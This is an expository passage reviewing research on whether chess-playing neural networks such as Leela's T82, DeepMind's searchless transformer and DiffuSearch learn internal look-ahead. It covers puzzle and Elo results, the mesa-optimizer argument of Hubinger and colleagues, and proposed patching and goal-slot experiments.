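Training on labels from longer Stockfish searches did not produce a better small network. When Ruoss and colleagues raised Stockfish's search time from 50 to 500 milliseconds per move, the network's score on 1,000 puzzles went from 84.0% to 83.3%, with slightly higher scores in between. The larger network might have gained more. But if the small one were learning to carry out Stockfish's search, one might expect labels from deeper searches to help it at least a little.

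The number of layers affected puzzle accuracy. Ruoss and colleagues varied it while holding the number of parameters fixed, because a transformer could unroll the steps of a search across its layers. Accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A network with two layers has little room to follow a line of moves, so look-ahead could explain the jump at eight. The jump could also occur because deeper networks can build complex patterns from simpler ones, and the dip at four layers suggests that some of the variation comes from how well each training run went.

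### Strong play and odd failures

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" suggests that the gap arises partly because people resign lost positions while programs play on, and partly because people and programs rarely play each other, which makes their ratings hard to compare.

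Some of the network's failures aren't evidence for or against look-ahead. The network receives the current position without the history, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It can also take longer than necessary to win. In one game, a 9-million-parameter version had a mate in 3 but chose a mate in 5. Stockfish had labeled both as a 100% chance of winning, so training didn't favor the shorter one. To fix this on Lichess, the researchers added a program that plays Stockfish's choice when the top five moves all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms that they win. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from Stockfish's search, though only in positions that were already won.

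The tactical blunders are more relevant to look-ahead. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most losses to other programs resulted from a single tactical mistake. In one game, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn to g4, which opened the queen's path to h3, and took the bishop on the next turn. A search of four moves would have found this. So the network either does not look ahead in every position or does it unreliably.

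The small network's rating against programs fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960, in line with the tournaments Mészáros and colleagues ran.

### Equal strength, different methods

Ruoss and colleagues measured only how close the network's outputs come to Stockfish's. They conclude that transformers can approximate sophisticated algorithms and are more than statistical pattern recognisers. But a network can approximate the result of a search without carrying out any of its steps.

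Their own tournament shows that a player's rating is a poor guide to its method. The 270-million-parameter network scored 2299 and the policy of Leela's T82 scored 2292, a difference well within the margin of error. An outside program compares the first network's moves after about 30 passes, while T82's policy chooses in one pass. The first network also solved 95.4% of the puzzles and T82's policy solved 88.6%, so two players of equal strength can be good at different things.

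The Leela developers responded with their own comparison. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge it in the final version of their paper and accept that Leela's newer transformers outperform theirs at a similar size and with less computation. Monroe and colleagues later published an updated comparison, with the DeepMind network's rating fixed at 2299. "Leela-CF" is a transformer with 191 million parameters, and "Leela-CNN" is a convolutional network of about the same size.

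| Network | How it chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved | Arithmetic operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | Policy, one pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CF | Value, one pass per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | Value, one pass per legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela-CNN | Policy, one pass | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |

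Leela-CF's policy plays somewhat better than the DeepMind network with about one fifty-sixth of the computation, and it is 278 rating points stronger than the convolutional network. The developers credit an architecture that suits the geometry of the board. In a transformer, any square can exchange information with any other in a single layer. This would help a network follow a line of play, but it would help just as much in spotting a pin or a distant threat, so ratings can't be used to distinguish these abilities.

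### Outplaying the players in the training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) produced networks that play better than everyone they learned from, and explain this without look-ahead. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the text of Lichess games, as Karvonen did with Chess-GPT, but removed all games by players above a certain rating. With the cutoff at either 1000 or 1300, the networks reached a rating of around 1500.

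They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks a move from the network's probabilities. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, it picks each move with the probability the network gives it, and near zero it almost always picks the most probable move.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. A network that predicts these players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40%, so at temperature τ = 1 it plays that move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it plays the best move 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%, of the time, and near τ = 0 it does so almost 100% of the time. Lowering the temperature favors the best move because it is more common than any single mistake, even though most players make a mistake.

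Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their simplifying assumptions, the network cannot beat the best of its players at temperature τ = 1. Its prediction is then the average of what the players do, so its expected result is the average of theirs. A low temperature makes the network choose the most common move, which helps when the players' errors differ. But if 45% of players fall for the same trap and 40% play the move that avoids it, the network falls for it every time.

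Their measurements fit this account. Lowering the temperature for the network trained on players rated up to 1000 raised its chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions, as expected if the gain comes from avoiding occasional blunders. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The moves in its training data were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues propose that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500- and 2000-rated players. They say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning, only of errors averaging out.

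After about turn 15, nearly every position is new, so there are no earlier players' moves to count as votes. The network has to combine what players did in positions it treats as similar, and the voting theory does not explain how it determines which positions are similar. It could match patterns or follow lines of play. But the result removes one argument for look-ahead, because a network can play better than the people it learned from without calculating further than they did.

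### A test that seems to be missing

All the experiments that patched the squares of future moves and cut single attention weights used T82, including the later ones by Sandmann and colleagues. A brief literature search found no such test on an imitation-trained network, although one may exist. Litman's ablations come closest, but they remove whole heads without testing which future square a head reads from. It is therefore unknown whether training a network to predict human moves produces the mechanisms found in Leela.

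Maia-3 would suit the test well. Its tokens and policy head work like T82's, so the patching method should carry over almost unchanged. An experimenter could patch the mating square h4 in the position with the knight sacrifice on g6, with the rating set to 700, 1500 and 2500. If the network imitates its players' calculations as well as their moves, the effect of the patch should grow with the rating. An effect as large at 700 as at 2500 would suggest that the network finds the mate at every rating and then predicts that a weak player will miss it, much as T82 holds information about winning moves that it does not play.

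At 700 the sacrifice would start with a very low probability, but Sandmann and colleagues solved the same problem for T82's failures by measuring changes in log odds. The DeepMind network would be harder to test because it receives the first move as part of its input and outputs a value for it. Patching would then show whether the rest of the line affects that value. Chess-GPT and the networks of Zhang and colleagues use characters of text as tokens, so there is no square to patch, and an experimenter would first have to find where the network stores the future move.

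## The argument from predicting a searcher to searching

The case for expecting Leela's mechanisms in networks that predict people's moves rests on an argument about training. Jenner found a version of it convincing before his project began. As he recalls in the post by Jenner and colleagues, he felt fairly sure that any network as strong as Leela's policy had to do something like search. He was reasoning from how well the network plays. A version that reasons from the training data has four steps:

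1. The players or engines behind the recorded moves chose them by search.
2. Simple rules about the current position can't fully predict those moves, so they leave some prediction error.
3. Training favours any computation that removes this error.
4. Search would remove it, so a well-trained predictor comes to search.

### When training should produce a searcher

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when training will produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training can narrow the options in advance by tuning the network's rules, or the trained network can narrow them after it sees the position.

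Many networks get far more computation in training than in use, and Hubinger and colleagues expect such networks to consist mostly of tuned rules. They see chess, Go and shogi as exceptions because the positions are too varied for rules tuned in advance to cover well. The best programs of the time relied on a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network that played chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like one.

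A toy model makes the reasoning explicit. Let P be the optimization that training can supply and N the number of situations that each need a different policy. The network applies x bits of its own in each situation, and building that ability costs training f(x) bits. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training spreads the effort it doesn't spend on building the search over all N situations, while the network can direct all of its effort at the one it faces. Suppose P is 10,000 bits, and building a search that supplies x bits takes f(x) = x² bits. With 10 situations, the best x is 5, so the network's search supplies 5 of the roughly 1,000 bits applied to each situation. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and search supplies 50 of 125 bits. With 1,000, it is best to spend all of P on building the search.

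Two assumptions make the argument look stronger for chess than it is. The first is that every situation needs a completely different policy, but a rule about forks or pins helps in millions of positions, so N is far smaller than the number of positions. The second is that x can grow without limit, but a network has only so much computation available, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. If a single pass could supply at most 10 bits, search would provide 10 of the 109 bits in the case with 100 situations.

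Hubinger and colleagues also argue from simplicity. A general procedure for solving mazes takes fewer words to describe than turn-by-turn directions through a long maze. If training favours simple solutions, it may favour a search procedure over a long list of rules.

Who produced the training data matters only in Hubinger and colleagues' discussion of networks that model people, not in the toy model or the maze. They suggest that predicting people's choices might require something like human judgment, and that a network that can reason about optimizers could probably use the same machinery to optimize. This part of their paper is closest to the four-step argument.

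### Predicting is harder than playing

The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a different reason to expect powerful computation inside predictors. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, which can take more ability than writing it. For example, someone can write down the product of two primes, followed by the primes, just by multiplying, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it. People may also spend hours on a text that the model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per word. Leela's policy is in a similar position, since it has to predict the result of a whole search in one pass.

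Yudkowsky applies this to mistakes as well. An actress who can predict exactly which errors someone will make, and act them out, need not be as error-prone herself. Similarly, a network that perfectly predicted a weak player's blunders might need to understand the position better than the player does.

This supports the third step of the argument but counts against the fourth. Yudkowsky would be surprised if the predictor ended up thinking as people do, because its task is different from the person's and harder. The computation that best predicts a chess player need not be the player's own. The difficulty of the task also doesn't mean that a network will master it, and Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. One commenter on the post noted that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach.

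### Where the steps are weak

The first step holds for Leela's training data but only partly for human games, especially blitz, where people play many moves from habit. Even Leela's search starts from the move probabilities of an earlier network. In positions where the search only confirms those probabilities, T82 can match the target by reproducing them.

A more basic problem is that the search behind a record can affect the network only through the moves it leads to. If two players would make the same move in every position, one by calculating and the other by looking it up in an enormous table, their records would be identical, and training on either would produce the same network. The argument therefore depends on the claim that these moves are hard to predict without searching.

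The second step is easy to accept for simple rules, since the weak network Little Demon 2 fails on the filtered puzzles. But T82 is far larger, and many complicated patterns fall between simple rules and search.

The third step ignores how much of the network's capacity is needed to remove each error. Suppose look-ahead would raise the recorded move's probability from 10% to 50% in one position out of a hundred. This would lower the loss by about 1.61 in that position and by 0.016 on average. Better judgement that raised the probability from 50% to 51% in every position would lower the average loss by 0.020. Training would favour both, but a network of limited size may not have room for both. The puzzles that T82 "forgets" show that training can leave such errors in place even when the search would have found the right move almost every time.

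Training also works by small changes, each of which generally has to improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues note that a search procedure may bring no benefit until much of it is in place, in which case training might never find it. This is less of an obstacle in chess, where even checking whether the opponent can recapture is useful. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues suspects that search is also harder to learn when a network's layers do not share weights, because each layer that performs a step of the search has to learn that step separately.

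The fourth step is mistaken because a network can produce the same results as a search without searching. A network that stored the right answer for each input could match a search perfectly, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would not be an optimizer. They also expect limits on running time to favour rules worked out during training, and a single pass through 15 layers is a strict limit. Networks that can save intermediate results have more room to search, and researchers have found planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban.

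Even if a predictor does look ahead, the players' search may not be the reason. A chess move is good because of what can follow it, so looking ahead would help to some extent in predicting any records where good moves appear more often than they would by chance. This would be true whether the players calculated, relied on patterns or were lucky.

### One network, four sets of moves

The results from Leela don't distinguish between these explanations, because its training moves come from a search and are also very strong. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, too, that chess itself may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Their comparisons with an untrained copy of T82 and with Little Demon 2 don't isolate the effect of the training moves. Neither does comparing the two Othello networks, which were trained on very different amounts of data. Nobody appears to have run the same tests on a matched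 chess network trained on weak or random play.

A suitable control would train T82's architecture four times, on random legal moves, weak players' moves, strong players' moves and the results of a search. Each network would see the same number of positions, and the experimenter would repeat each run from several random starting points. A few choices would keep the comparison fair:

- The networks would have no value head. Learning to predict the results of games would teach them something about where lines lead, whoever chose the moves.
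- Every target would be a single move. For the search, the experimenter would draw one move at random according to the visit shares, because a full distribution contains more information than one human move.
- Weak and strong players reach different positions. Extra networks trained on search moves for each group's positions would show how much the positions matter on their own.

The experimenter would then test all four networks on the same puzzles and altered boards. The network trained on random moves would solve almost none of the puzzles, so the experimenter would measure changes in the correct move's log odds and give the probes the correct first move, as Sandmann and colleagues did for T82's failures.

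In the knight puzzle, the main measurement would again be the effect of patching h4, where the rook gives mate. The experimenter would also measure the effect of replacing the whole board with the altered one. Otherwise, if patching h4 had no effect, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the alteration doesn't affect the network's output at all or affects it without involving h4.

The network trained on random moves should give every legal move about the same probability, roughly 3.3% if there are 30. Patching h4 should not affect the knight's move to g6, because that move is legal on both boards. But this network would still have to learn which squares each piece attacks, because a player may not leave their king open to capture, so it might develop piece movement heads like T82's. If a probe could also find the 3rd move in this network, its success on T82 would be much weaker evidence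 of look-ahead. The network trained on random moves is therefore a stricter control than one with random weights.

| Training moves | Expected effect of patching h4 if deeper search by the players causes look-ahead | Expected effect if any reasonably good moves cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | None |
| Weak human | Small | Clear |
| Strong human | Larger | Clear |
| Search visits | Largest | Clear |

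A steady rise in look-ahead from networks trained on weak players' moves to networks trained on search would still be ambiguous, because stronger players usually also search more deeply. It could help to compare networks trained on two engines with the same rating, one that searches shallowly but evaluates positions carefully and one that searches deeply but evaluates them crudely. If the network trained on the deep searcher's moves showed more look-ahead, playing strength alone could not explain the difference.

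### Training on a written search

T82 learned only the conclusions of a search, but a network can also learn the steps. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) compare networks trained in both ways in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They first trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text about board games, including 54.3 billion Stockfish evaluations of chess moves. The model outputs the legal moves with a value for each, followed by the best move. In their tournament it reached an estimated Elo of 2923, level with the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues.

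When a separate program ran an MCTS with this network, the rating rose to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and to 3209 with 2,000. Training on Stockfish's evaluations had therefore left errors that an explicit search could remove. If the network does search internally, that search falls well short of replacing an explicit one.

For the second approach, Schultz and colleagues wrote out search trees as text. Each tree covered up to five promising moves at each position, to a depth of up to three, with values from Stockfish. The text follows one line to its end, passes the value back to the earlier moves, and then turns to the next line. It ends with the chosen move. They trained the existing network further on a mix of 40% search trees and 60% ordinary evaluations.

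The resulting network performs the search without an outside program. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out the three most promising lines one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and its playing strength rose with the size of the tree.

This shows that a transformer can learn to search when its training data contain the steps, but it is not evidence that training on conclusions alone teaches the same procedure. The transformer also writes out its search as text over thousands of passes through the network, and each pass can use the text from earlier ones, which T82 cannot do.

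### Training on future positions

A third option is to train a network on the positions that come next, without a search tree. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* with a chess network called DiffuSearch. Given the current position, it generates the next four moves and the three positions between them. In training, Stockfish chose the moves for both sides.

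DiffuSearch is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines its output over several steps. Here the noise consists of blanks. In training, the experimenters hide some of the text that describes the future, and the network fills it in. The loss is

L = −Σ_t λ_t · E[ Σ_(hidden n) log p(x_n | visible text) ],  λ_t = 1 − (t − 1)/T

where x_n is a hidden piece of text, E is an average over training examples and random choices of what to hide, and T is the number of steps, normally 20. A higher t means that more of the text is hidden, and such cases count for less.

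To choose a move, the network starts with the whole future blank and fills in everything at once. It then blanks out the 95% it is least confident about and fills that in again, repeating the process with 90% and so on until nothing is blank. The prediction for each part of the text can draw on every other part, so the network can revise the first move in light of the positions that follow.

Ye and colleagues trained several small transformers of the same basic design on positions from 10,000 games:

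| What the network learned to predict | Agreement with Stockfish's move | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 22.1% | 4.0% | 1075 |
| Next move and position value, used with MCTS (100 simulations) | 27.3% | 6.9% | 1186 |
| Value of each move | 31.5% | 12.7% | 1294 |
| Next move and future (DiffuSearch) | 41.3% | 39.5% | 1728 |

With 100,000 training games, DiffuSearch was rated 1995 and the network trained only on the next move was rated 1467. DiffuSearch also outperformed MCTS, but the search relied on a value network trained on the same small dataset, and Ye and colleagues suspect that errors in that network weakened the search.

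"Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion" describes DiffuSearch as doing implicit search, but the paper's own controls make this doubtful. In each version below, the first move in the training data was Stockfish's choice, and only what followed it changed.

| Future in the training data | Training method | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | Diffusion | 22.7% |
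| Random moves and the positions they lead to | Diffusion | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | Diffusion | 41.3% |
| Stockfish's moves without the positions | Diffusion | 15.1% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | Ordinary | 27.4% |

Random continuations gave about 90% of the improvement. A network trained on them learns to follow the first move with random ones, which are little evidence of whether the first move was good. Most of the gain therefore probably did not come from following the best line. Learning how moves change the board may have helped a small network interpret positions, which it receives as strings of characters. The extra 1.8 percentage points from Stockfish's continuations could reflect look-ahead along a good line.

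With ordinary training, the transformer wrote the first move before the future positions, so it could not use those positions to choose the move. The network that Schultz and colleagues trained on search trees avoids this problem by writing the tree before its final choice.

The futures DiffuSearch generates are also unreliable. With 10,000 training games, its first move was almost always legal, but its fourth was legal only about half the time. Training on 100,000 games made the futures much more accurate. An intervention could test whether they influence the choice of first move, and it would be easier than in Leela because DiffuSearch writes the future out. The experimenter would change one future position in the text so that the planned mate no longer works, hold that position fixed, and let the network fill in the rest. If the network still chose the same first move, it was probably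 not relying on that line.

### Look-ahead without a represented goal

Even clear evidence of look-ahead would not show that Leela is a mesa-optimizer, because it would not establish that Leela searches over options or has an objective for ranking them. In the post written with colleagues, Jenner gives an example of look-ahead without search. A network might examine one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, choose a safe alternative by a rule of thumb.

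He suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but he doubts that it contains a compact objective. Any search it has learned would be specific to chess and would probably depend on many rules of thumb. One part of the network might favour checks, another might penalise lost material, and a third might recognise mating patterns. Together they could select winning moves without the goal of winning being represented anywhere in the network.

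Jenner also considers it quite unlikely that Leela's search is retargetable, meaning that it has what he calls a "goal slot", where one could insert a new objective and have the same search pursue it. His team did not look for such a slot. He adds that their results could not show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually coincides with winning.

Hubinger and colleagues cite the network TreeQN as an example of what an optimizer inside a network might look like. Its designers built in a tree search, so the search has a known location and the values it compares are easy to find. Nobody has located either in Leela. The closest result is the steering experiment by Sandmann and colleagues, which changed how heavily T82 weighted danger but did not give it a different goal.

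A commenter on Jenner's post suggested that an explicit objective may matter less than he assumed. If researchers could identify the future actions on which a system bases its present choice, they might detect a harmful plan without finding the goal behind it. Jenner thought this was a good point but doubted that the method would transfer easily. Unlike most real-world planning, chess has clearly defined positions and moves, and strong engines that researchers can use to determine which line to look for.

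One could test for a goal slot in positions where one line forces checkmate and another forces stalemate, which is a draw. The experimenter would use one group of these positions to look for a small change to the activations that makes T82 choose stalemate, then apply the same change to positions with different pieces and tactics. If T82 reliably chose stalemate there too, and still found the moves needed to force it, that would be good evidence of a replaceable objective. If the change worked only in positions like those used to find it, it would more likely have altered a few patterns.
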